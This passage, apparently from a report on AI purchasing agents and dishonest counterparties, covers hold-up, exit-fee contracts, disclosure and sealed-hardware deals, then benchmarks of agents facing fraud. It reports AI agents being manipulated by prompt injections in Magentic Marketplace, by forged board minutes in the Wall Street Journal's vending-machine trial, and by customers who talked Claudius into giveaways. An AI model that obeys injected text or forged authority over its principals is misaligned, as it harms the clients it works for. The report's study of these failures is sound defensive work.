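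Losses stayed within the limit in tests with up to 10,000 false identities, but the limit rises if honest agents come to trust a patient cheat. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for one-cent purchases. New sellers must also pay to obtain their first trust, which is another form of dues. A malicious buyer can use up honest agents' trust with false complaints, but it has to buy from honest sellers first. If chains can have at most four links, every $100 it spends lets it destroy up to $300 of trust.

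### What a record proves after the model changes

A genuine record shows how an identity behaved, but its software or owner may have changed since. Singh points out that an owner can sell an ERC-8004 identity together with its feedback, and that a model update can change an agent's behavior overnight. The owner can also change the agent's instructions or tools. Sun and colleagues argue that evidence of an agent's ability must cover its full configuration, including its tools and memory, and must specify how long the evidence remains valid. Secure hardware can help show which program did a particular job, but good ratings for an old program are weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

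The record can still act as a deposit after the model changes. An owner with $1,900 of future profit at stake has a good reason to test a new model before using it. That reason disappears if the owner can sell the identity before customers notice that quality has fallen.

Someone who buys an identity for its good record loses the purchase price if they ruin that record. But if a clean record sells for $500, a thief can buy one, steal $3,000 and make $2,500. The agent should therefore not rely on such a record to deter a theft of more than $500, however many good ratings it contains, and should check whether the identity has recently changed owners.

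### Honest sellers without capital

Deposits favor sellers who have money, whether or not they are honest. With a deposit of $400 a batch, a seller filling ten orders at once has to lock up $4,000 to earn $1,000. If capital costs 10% a year, locking up $4,000 for two weeks costs about $15, which an established firm can afford. An honest newcomer with $200 in savings cannot take one order unless someone lends them the rest of the deposit. The agent also loses, because it has fewer sellers to choose from and those that remain can charge more.

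This is a strong objection to large deposits, but there are ways to make them smaller. A seller who delivers one batch at a time can reuse the same $400 deposit for ten batches. If the agent splits the data into $40 batches, a $40 deposit is enough. If better evidence raises a cheat's chance of forfeiture from 75% to 95%, the deposit for a full-size batch falls from $400 to $316.

The seller can also build up a deposit from its earnings. If a neutral party holds back $80 from each of the first five payments, the seller still receives $20 more than each batch costs to make, and the deposit reaches $400 after the fifth. Until then, the agent is only partly protected. An underwriter may also guarantee a seller it has checked.

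The agent sometimes does better not requiring a deposit. If it believes 90% of the sellers who cannot afford one are honest, and it needs only 80% to break even, it can accept them within its usual limits. It should keep tracking how many default, because dropping the deposit may attract cheats.

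## Commitments that cannot be undone

A supplier that never breaks a promise can still take most of an agent's profit once the agent depends on it. Suppose the purchasing agent can connect its client's systems to one supplier's data service. The connecting software costs $3,000 to build and will bring in $5,000 after the supplier's running costs. But it will work only with that supplier, and the two sides have not yet agreed on a price for the service.

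Once the agent has spent the $3,000, the supplier can demand a share of the $5,000. The agent can't recover its money whether or not there is a deal, so the two sides bargain over the whole $5,000. An even split gives the agent $2,500, which is $500 less than it spent. An agent that foresees this hold-up won't invest, and the two sides miss out on a joint gain of $2,000. If both sides expect an even split, hold-up prevents every investment that returns less than twice its cost.

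### Three accounts of hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, calculated how much one side can take from the other. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press. Moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day, so once it is installed, the printer would accept anything above $2,500 rather than move it. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can cut its payment to just above that and take nearly $2,000 a day from the printer. Without the second publisher, it could take nearly $3,000.

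The printer can also demand better terms by threatening to delay printing, because a newspaper that misses a day loses a lot of money. Either side can disguise its demands. The publisher may claim that business is bad, and the printer may report breakdowns, and neither excuse is easy to disprove in court. Klein and colleagues use this risk to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers did not. Printing a book can be delayed, and a press anywhere in the country can do it.

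Williamson described how competition disappears over the course of a deal. Many suppliers may bid at the start, but after one side has invested in the relationship, neither can easily replace the other. He was mostly concerned with the time and money the two then waste haggling.

In the theory that Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and later John Moore, bargaining goes smoothly, but the harm is that nobody makes the investment in the first place. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract for coal, but they can't list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, the plant needs coal with little ash, which costs the mine more to produce. Because the contract doesn't mention ash and coal from elsewhere would be expensive to transport, the mine can charge heavily for switching. A plant owner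 who expects this may build halfway between several mines instead, even though that raises transport costs from the start.

### Long contracts, ownership and a second supplier

The agent can reduce the danger by fixing the supplier's charge before spending anything. If the supplier agrees to take $1,000 of the $5,000, each side ends up $1,000 ahead. The result is the same if the supplier instead pays $1,500 toward the software and the two later split the $5,000 evenly. Hart points out that such a payment works only for investments that a contract can specify. A supplier can check an invoice for software, but not how much care the agent took in adapting it.

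Long-term contracts also go out of date. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, which protected Fisher's investment in specialized machinery. To stop Fisher from exploiting its position, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and provided for arbitration. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either side had expected. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to the car factories. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. The case is famous, but Ronald Coase and other economists later disputed that Fisher had exploited General Motors at all, which weakens it as evidence.

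Even a clear contract may give little protection, because the other side can break it and let the dispute drag on. Klein and colleagues give the example of Westinghouse, which canceled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had not ruled, and the customers who had settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised.

In Hart's theory, the owner of an asset has the right to decide how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover. A power company that owns a coal mine can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. But if nobody else can run the mine, buying it achieves little, because the manager can demand a huge raise.

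Buying the other side also gives it less reason to invest. Suppose the manager of the data service could make an improvement worth $500 with $300 of effort. As the owner, she would keep the $500 and do the work. As an employee, she would need the new owner's permission, and if the owner took half the gain, she would lose $50 by making the improvement. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more. An agent with a $10,000 budget can rarely buy its supplier, but it can insist that its client own the connecting software and the converted data.

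A second supplier helps even if it isn't as good as the first. If the software would bring in $2,000 with another supplier, the agent has to share only the remaining $3,000. An even split leaves it with $3,500, or $500 more than it spent. The agent might do better by spending an extra $400 on software that works equally well with two suppliers. If they compete for its business, it could keep nearly all of the $5,000 and gain almost $1,600. But if the agent divides its orders, each supplier expects less future business and has less to lose by cheating.

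### The value of keeping options open

Now suppose the two sides have settled the price and the agent would keep the whole $5,000, but it thinks there is only a 70% chance that the supplier is honest. If the supplier is dishonest, the software is worthless. Investing at once is worth

0.7 × $5,000 − $3,000 = $500

on average. If the agent could first run a $300 trial that reveals the truth, it would spend the $3,000 only on an honest supplier, and the plan would be worth

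0.7 × ($5,000 − $3,000) − $300 = $1,100

A perfect trial saves the agent from wasting $3,000 in the 30% of cases where the supplier is dishonest. This saves $900 on average, so the agent should pay at most $900 for the trial.

Economists first studied this question for land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered whether to develop a natural area whose value is still uncertain. Development is permanent, while an undeveloped area can still be developed later. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that the usual method compares developing now with preserving forever, which leaves out the option of waiting to learn more before deciding. The extra expected benefit from waiting is called the *quasi-option value*. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investments, in which the right to invest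 resembles a financial option and investing uses it up. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that basic versions of the two theories are formally equivalent.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so a firm would be mistaken to build now just because $300 is more than zero.

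The agent's best choice depends on how much it already trusts the supplier:

| Chance the supplier is honest | Invest at once | Run the $300 trial first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$2,500 | −$100 | Walk away |
| 50% | −$500 | $700 | Trial |
| 70% | $500 | $1,100 | Trial |
| 90% | $1,500 | $1,500 | Either |
| 95% | $1,750 | $1,600 | Invest at once |

A trial lowers the break-even chance of honesty from 60% to 15%, so the agent can consider many suppliers it would otherwise have to reject.

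The trial must be able to expose a cheat, however. If a dishonest supplier passes with probability *m*, the plan is worth $1,100 − $900*m*, and investing at once is better when *m* is more than two thirds. A cheat who always behaves well during trials reduces the plan's value to $200, because the agent pays $300 for a trial that reveals nothing.

### When waiting is the mistake

Delaying a decision helps only if the agent learns something in the meantime. An agent that waits a week without testing anything or gathering information knows no more than when it started. The OECD likewise notes that delay has no benefit if the ignorance can't be resolved.

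Delay can also cost more than the information is worth. In Pindyck's example, a firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because it would lose more in revenue by waiting than it would save by avoiding a bad investment. The agent's trial is worth $600 more than investing at once, so the agent should skip the trial if the delay would cost more than $600, or if there is more than about a 43% chance that a rival will take the offer during the trial.

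Waiting can itself cause permanent damage. Delaying action on climate change avoids spending that might prove unnecessary, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points are close. An agent that suspects a seller of misusing a login faces a similar choice. Canceling the login may delay a delivery by a day, but leaving it open during an investigation could expose all the client's files.

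There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay.

### Contracts with an exit fee

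An agent sometimes has to commit before it can learn what it needs to know. The law lets consumers cancel some purchases free of charge for a few days. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes a more general arrangement for software agents, the *leveled commitment contract*, in which either side may leave at any time by paying the other a fee they agreed at the start. The fee can range from zero, which leaves both sides free to go, to an amount so high that the contract is binding in practice.

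An exit fee lets a party leave without giving a reason, so it has no need to lie about why. If the contract instead lists what happens in every situation, one side may lie about events that only it can see. The parties also can't foresee every situation, and the list soon becomes too long.

In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, restated in dollars, a buyer needs one job done and a seller can take only one job. The buyer will later get an outside offer to do the job for between $0 and $100, and the seller will get an outside offer of between $0 and $110 for its work, with every price in each range equally likely. No binding contract suits both, because the buyer expects to pay $50 elsewhere and the seller expects to earn $55.

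They can still agree on a price of $52.50 with an exit fee of $30 for the buyer and $20 for the seller. The buyer's average cost falls from $50 to about $46, and the seller's average income rises from $55 to about $62. Both gain because each can still leave the deal for a much better offer.

The fees have to suit the price. If the buyer's fee is high enough that the buyer never leaves, both sides gain from the contract only when the seller's fee is between $2.50 and about $34. Below that range, the buyer would do better without the contract, and above it, the seller would.

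When one side has made an investment, the other side's exit fee should reflect what the investor would lose if it left. *Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) explains that breaking a contract is efficient when performing it would cost more than it benefits everyone involved. If the fee equals the investor's loss, the other side will leave only if it gains more than the investor loses.

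If the data supplier has agreed to charge $1,000, for example, the agent expects to receive $4,000 once its software is ready. The supplier's exit fee might start at $200 and rise to $4,000 as the agent completes the work. The supplier's threat to leave unless it gets another $1,500 then isn't believable, and if it does leave, the agent loses nothing. Sandholm and Lesser also recommend fees that rise over time, but to stop software agents from endlessly leaving contracts and signing them again.

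The agent still has to be able to collect the fee, so the supplier may need to put up a deposit. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) adds that the fee clauses may not cover every event, and that a party may use legal arguments to avoid paying.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

A party that wants to leave may hold off in the hope that the other will leave first and pay the fee. Suppose the seller in the example gets an outside offer of $80. If it leaves, it keeps $60 after paying its $20 fee, which is better than the contract price of $52.50. But there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will find a price below $22.50 and leave. The seller would then get $80 from its new customer and $30 from the buyer. Staying is therefore worth

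0.225 × $110 + 0.775 × $52.50 = $65.44

on average, so the seller stays. It leaves only for an offer above about $87, although any offer above $72.50 would cover its fee. Sometimes both sides would be better off if one of them left, but each waits for the other and the contract stays in force. Sandholm and Lesser show that exit fees can still benefit both sides despite this.

The procedure for leaving a contract also matters. If the seller has to decide first, the buyer has no reason to wait. If they decide at the same time, each wants to announce last, because a party that sees the other leave can collect the fee by claiming it meant to stay. To prevent this, Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the two sides exchange encrypted decisions and reveal the keys only after both decisions have arrived. Sandholm and Zhou (1999) found in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* that the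 procedures they compared give the same total gain if the parties choose the best price and fees for each procedure. This holds only for parties that care about average results and not about risk.

A deceptive party can also hide how likely it is to leave. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a seller turns down a sure $55 to sign a contract for $60 with a buyer whose exit fee is $10. The seller believes the buyer can't find a price below $50 elsewhere and so will never leave. If the buyer can in fact expect any price from $0 to $100, it will leave half the time. With the $55 offer gone, the seller will average $35. Sellers can protect themselves by basing the buyer's exit fee on what they would lose if the buyer left, which they know, rather than on how likely the buyer seems to leave.

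### The case for binding oneself

Exit rights make a promise less valuable to the other side. Suppose the data supplier charges $1,000 but has a 30% chance of leaving after the agent has spent its $3,000. If the supplier can leave for free, the agent loses $200 on average. The agent will invest only if the supplier has to pay it more than $667 to leave.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom. He observed that a corporation's legal privileges include the right to be sued, which is useful because it lets others rely on its promises. The supplier also gains by limiting its own freedom. If it stays free to bargain later, the agent doesn't invest and the supplier earns nothing, but if it binds itself to charge $1,000, it earns $1,000.

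*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitments, which penalize breaking a promise, from hard ones, which remove the option, as when an army burns its boats. An investment that would be worthless outside the relationship can work as a soft commitment, like the money franchisees spend fitting out rented premises. Klein and colleagues describe an ice cream chain that did this by making its franchisees buy all their equipment except one patented part, without which the rest had little resale value. The arrangement also exposed honest franchisees to hold-up, since the chain could demand better terms once they had invested.

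A contract binds a party only if nobody will release that party from it. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) studied firms that use debt contracts to commit themselves to aggressive competition. If the firm and its lender have the same information, they may quietly renegotiate when the commitment becomes inconvenient, so rivals have less reason to believe it. An agent should likewise be skeptical of a buyer who says that its contract with its bank forbids paying more than $400, because the bank might agree to change the contract.

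Software can make commitments much harder to change. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines irrevocable programs, such as smart contracts, that can read each other and respond. It finds a clear advantage in committing first, and a dishonest supplier could use this advantage for hold-up. After the agent had spent its $3,000, the supplier could publish an unchangeable program that provides the service only if it receives $4,900 of the $5,000. The agent would then gain $100 by accepting and nothing by refusing. The agent could defend itself by committing beforehand never to pay more than $1,000, but if both programs were already running, there would be no deal.

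A party can also win trust by making its plans readable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) argues that if a party can see at signing that the other plans to cheat, it will refuse to sign. This can deter even a breach at the end of a deal, such as withholding the last payment, but only if the breach would leave the victim worse off than having no contract. If the buyer of ten data batches plans to withhold the last $400, for example, the seller might sign anyway, because it would still gain $600.

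### Arrow's disclosure paradox

A party that reveals information cannot undo that commitment by paying an exit fee. Schelling described a case where this permanence helps. A kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. If the victim first confesses to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail, the victim's promise to stay silent becomes believable.

In trade, disclosure more often prevents a deal. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose a seller has a new data-cleaning method worth $10,000 to the purchasing agent's client but only $4,000 to the seller. The agent has no reason to believe the method works unless the seller explains it, but after hearing the explanation, the agent can use it for free. The seller therefore keeps the method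 secret and earns $4,000, and the two sides forgo the additional $6,000 that a sale would have created.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. After he revealed his marine chronometer, officials kept changing the conditions for the reward, and he waited forty years for it. The paper also cites a study of 1,600 start-ups, which found that many deals with investors never happen because founders fear imitation. A nondisclosure agreement lets the victim sue afterward, but the victim must discover that the other side is using the secret and then prove it.

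### Partial disclosure and narrow access

A seller can reveal part of what it knows and charge for the rest. This works well for data, because a sample of 20 records gives away only those records, but less well for an idea, which a single sentence may reveal in full.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a seller prove a statement about a secret without revealing the secret. But the buyer has to know which statements to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift but gets an elephant, after receiving proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. A proof can also reveal too much, because merely knowing that something is possible may help a rival. During the Second World War, proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have saved competing programs from pursuing dead ends.

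Agents can also limit disclosure through access rights. For example, a data seller might ask for a login to the client's storage when it only needs to deliver files. The agent can instead let the seller add files to one empty folder for an hour, without permission to read anything. This turns an unknown possible loss into a small and fairly predictable one.

An expiry date on a seller's access stops the seller from adding or deleting files later, but it doesn't erase copies the seller has already made. An agent granting read access should therefore worry more about which files the seller can open than about how long the access lasts. A client may also want a person to approve any disclosure that could do serious harm before the agent makes it.

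### AI agents in sealed hardware

Stephenson and colleagues propose letting AI agents inspect a secret in a place from which it can't escape. They use a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer chip designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing or changing what happens inside. For the data-cleaning method, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The buyer and seller each send an AI agent into the sealed environment.
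2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the method.
3. The seller's agent shows the method to the buyer's agent, which evaluates it.
4. The two agents negotiate a price.
5. If both accept, the system releases the method to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

The buyer's agent learns what the method is worth, but the buyer must pay to learn the details. In the model, the two sides split the extra $6,000 evenly, so the seller gets $7,000 and the buyer gains $3,000.

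The hardware is not perfectly secure, so the proposal splits the secret among several operators, none of whom can read it alone. Suppose *k* operators would have to work together to steal it. Each has a chance *d* of triggering detection, and each pays a penalty *C* if the theft is detected. The secret is safe from them if it is worth no more than

*C* × *k* × [1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*] / (1 − *d*)^*k*

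With a 20% chance of detection and a $10,000 penalty, a single operator can be trusted with a secret worth up to $2,500. If a theft requires three operators, the limit rises to about $28,600. But this assumes that their chances of detection are independent and that someone can collect the penalties.

If a secret is worth more than the limit, the seller can choose to disclose just part of it. Suppose the limit is $6,000 and the seller has a divisible method worth $10,000 to the buyer. It sells a part worth $6,000 to the buyer for $4,200 and keeps the rest, which is worth $1,600 to the seller. The seller ends up with $5,800 and the buyer gains $1,800, so both do better than with no deal.

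The AI agents may also make mistakes. The buyer's budget limits overpayment, and the seller's agent can reject an offer that is too low. In one calculation, where the most valuable invention is worth 1 and the seller normally gets 60% of the value, the buyer starts to lose money on average when the size of its agent's payment errors reaches 0.4. With a budget cap, that threshold rises to 0.6. The model treats these errors as independent of the invention's complexity, but AI agents may well make larger mistakes about complicated inventions, which are also the hardest to check.

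Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may extract secrets by exploiting flaws in the hardware or physically tampering with it. An AI agent may also be unable to tell whether its environment is secure. In the experiment in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the instructions to the language model playing the seller's agent explained the sealed environment. A cheat could give the same explanation to an agent running on an ordinary computer that records everything. The seller should therefore check the hardware's cryptographic evidence of what it is running before handing over the method.

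## How well AI agents spot dishonest counterparties

The better an agent can tell honest sellers from cheats, the less it needs the protection of limits, escrow and deposits. Suppose half the sellers offering data are cheats, and the purchasing agent turns away three quarters of the cheats and none of the honest sellers. Four fifths of the sellers it accepts are then honest, which is just enough to break even on a $4,000 prepayment. If it turns away only half of the cheats, the honest share falls to two thirds and the agent should refuse to prepay.

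An agent needs much better judgment when fewer sellers are honest. If only one seller in ten is honest, an agent that prepays must reject about 35 of every 36 dishonest sellers. If it pays batch by batch, with $400 at risk, it needs to reject only three of every four. An agent whose ability to detect fraud is untested should therefore risk only small amounts.

### The Agent Money Benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of judgment by having 12 AI models buy data on a budget. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in real digital dollars over x402, a pay-per-request protocol. A program then compared the payments on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the goods that arrived and the agent's expense report, so an agent could not pass by writing a convincing account of bad spending.

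Of the 80 payment tasks, 26 mainly tested agents against dishonest sellers, and the others tested calculation and budgeting. A seller might charge again for data the agent had already bought, quote more than its listed price or deliver the wrong item. Some tasks included a false payee that resembled the real one.

| Model | Tasks passed (of 80) | Dishonest-seller tasks passed (of 26) | Share of traps that worked | Average cost per task |
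|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 0% | $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | 0.8% | $1.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | 0.8% | $0.28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | 0% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | 0% | $0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | 2.4% | $1.97 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 | 13.2% | $0.13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 | 11.8% | $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | 8.0% | $0.44 |
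| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 | 18.3% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | 31.4% | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | 28.1% | $0.07 |

The top three models made no payment or budget errors, though two of them each accepted one wrong delivery. Nine of the 12 models, including those two, fell for a trap at least once. Repeat charges had the highest success rate, fooling agents in 52 of 108 encounters. Quotes above the list price fooled them in 60 of 343. Together these two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 traps that worked.

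An agent can avoid either trick by checking its own receipts and the seller's price list, even if it is a poor judge of character. An ordinary program could make both checks before every payment, which is one reason to put spending controls outside the agent.

Models from the same developer differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Sonnet still passed all 27 budgeting tasks. A client therefore can't rely on an agent's developer or budgeting performance to predict whether it will resist a dishonest counterparty.

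In one task, both models had already made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent each when a seller asked to be paid again for a filing sheet. Opus bought the sheet from another seller for a full cent. Sonnet paid the first seller another tenth of a cent and failed the task. Refusing to pay twice cost more in this case, but paying twice gives a seller a reason to ask for a third payment.

That task had a budget of 2.4 cents, but Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $1.43 per payment task, including the cost of running the model. For purchases this small, careful judgment can cost far more than the fraud it prevents. Price is also a poor guide to quality, since GPT-6.1 Sol resisted every trap at less than a fifth of Claude Fable 5.2's cost.

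The benchmark also included 76 research questions with live data, where an agent could waste money even if nobody cheated it. On one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each spent three quarters of a cent on the same price data, but GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero. Chen and colleagues estimated that a client who split its spending equally between the two kinds of task would waste between $21 and $71 of every $100, depending on the model. That is much more than the amount stolen, because a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent makes the whole cost of the task count as waste.

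Each model attempted each task only once. GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps it met, but a model that falls for 2% of traps would have about an 8% chance of doing the same. BlockRun, which created the benchmark, also runs the gateway that connected the agents to the models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### A year among fraudulent suppliers

Agents cannot detect some frauds before they pay. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by having each run an online store for a simulated year. Each model started with ¥100,000 and bought its stock from a list of 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Fixed rules set the suppliers' prices and decisions, and a language model only put these into words, so an agent could not persuade a supplier to go below its lowest price.

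Some fraudulent suppliers cheated during the negotiation by inflating prices, charging membership fees or promising discounts they never gave. Others negotiated like honest ones, then sent defective stock or only 60 to 70% of the goods. The agent therefore faced both hidden types and hidden actions, in the terms of Akerlof and Arrow.

The share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. An agent that spread its money evenly across the listed suppliers would have sent them about 26%. All the models approached fraudulent suppliers about as often as chance would predict, but they differed in how often they then ordered from them. Opus 4.7 ordered from 4% of the frauds it approached, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 32%.

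Agents mostly resisted the tricks they could see in the conversation. Membership-fee scams succeeded only three times in 90 runs, while suppliers of defective goods took 53% of the money that went to fraudsters. A small first order would have reduced the losses from defective goods, but better judgment before the purchase would not have prevented many of them. The simulation pooled stock from different suppliers, which made it harder to trace returns to the supplier responsible. A real buyer can keep each supplier's goods separate.

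Experience didn't help much either. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. The system deleted old conversations as they grew too long, but agents could keep up to 20 permanent notes. They used only about 2% of their actions for these notes, so many may have lost track of which suppliers had cheated them.

GPT-5.6 Sol sent 18% of its spending to frauds and still finished with the most money, about ¥1.43 million. Opus 4.7 finished with ¥259,000. The frauds in this simulation usually overcharged or delivered part of an order, so an agent could trade with them and survive. Sellers who kept the whole payment would have cost Sol much more.

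The rankings are also uncertain. Each model had five runs, and for 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of the share going to frauds exceeded the average. GLM 5.2 sent 2% to frauds at one reasoning setting and 20% at a higher one, which may be chance or may mean that longer reasoning doesn't make an agent more suspicious. The researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

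### What customers talked a shopkeeper into

Buyers can also cheat. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The employees who shopped there often tried to trick Claude.

In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee questioned giving staff a 25% discount when nearly all customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed within days.

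Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of a project in which Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Weeks with a loss became rare, but customers could still mislead Claudius. It was ready to fix a price for a large January order of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In a naming contest, one employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this and later announced that the colleague had become the shop's chief executive.

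The real chief executive was a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, whose job was to keep Claudius disciplined. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive. Both agents used the same underlying model, so Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A panel of similar AI arbiters would have the same problem.

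Procedures helped more. Before quoting a price, Claudius now had to research the product's cost and delivery time, and its inventory system showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links and collect the money before ordering, so a customer who changed their mind could not leave it with unwanted stock. These measures work whether or not the agent can recognize a dishonest customer. But Anthropic introduced many changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

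The *Wall Street Journal* then tried both versions in its newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima reprinted, nearly 70 journalists bargained with the first version. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and the agent cut all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although the journalists returned the PlayStation.

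The second version, with Seymour in charge, resisted for a while. Then a journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, who accepted it after they discussed it. A supervisor that gets its facts from the agent it supervises is likely to be deceived when that agent is. Seymour, whatever model it ran on, could have exposed the forgery by asking someone at Andon Labs.

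### False credentials and quick offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied deceptive advertising in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor, and agents acting for businesses answered their questions and made offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The researchers compared honest descriptions with five kinds of manipulation. Businesses claimed awards they had not won, invented reviews, or spread fear about competitors. The other two kinds were *prompt injections*, text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. In the milder version, the business told the agent to always choose it. In the stronger version, it announced a false emergency at its rivals.

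Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did badly, and injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Small, cheap models were also among the most easily fooled in the Agent Money Benchmark, but GPT-4o's result shows that a well-known model from a leading company can fail too.

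A seller could also win without lying, by answering first. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. This favors cheats, which can send an offer immediately without checking whether they can do the work. Showing agents more search results didn't help, as the benefit to customers fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 when they saw 100 results instead of three. An agent could avoid favoring fast sellers by waiting until a set time and then comparing all the offers.

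### Bad bargains that look fair

The loss from accepting a poor offer may never appear in an agent's records. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people would notice such losses. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then bargained over more than 500 items without human intervention and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

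Anthropic ran three other versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These gaps were substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was.

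Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. These averages don't adjust for differences between the items, so the smaller gaps that do are a better guide to the model's effect.

People whose agents used Haiku didn't seem to realize they had done worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people whose agents used Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey was small, so it may have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

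Escrow or a deposit would not have prevented the losses in the experiment, because nobody defaulted. If the buyer's gap stayed at 12% of the price for larger deals, which the experiment did not test, a weaker model would cost the purchasing agent about $490 on the $4,000 data purchase, nearly half of its $1,000 gain. Instructions to bargain hard are unlikely to fix this, since they had no significant effect on prices or sales in the experiment. Quotes from other sellers would at least show the client how much it was losing.

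### Does training for helpfulness make models easy marks?

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to run the shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The discounts and giveaways fit this explanation, because Claudius had the information it needed to refuse them and agreed they were a bad idea, but gave in again when customers asked.

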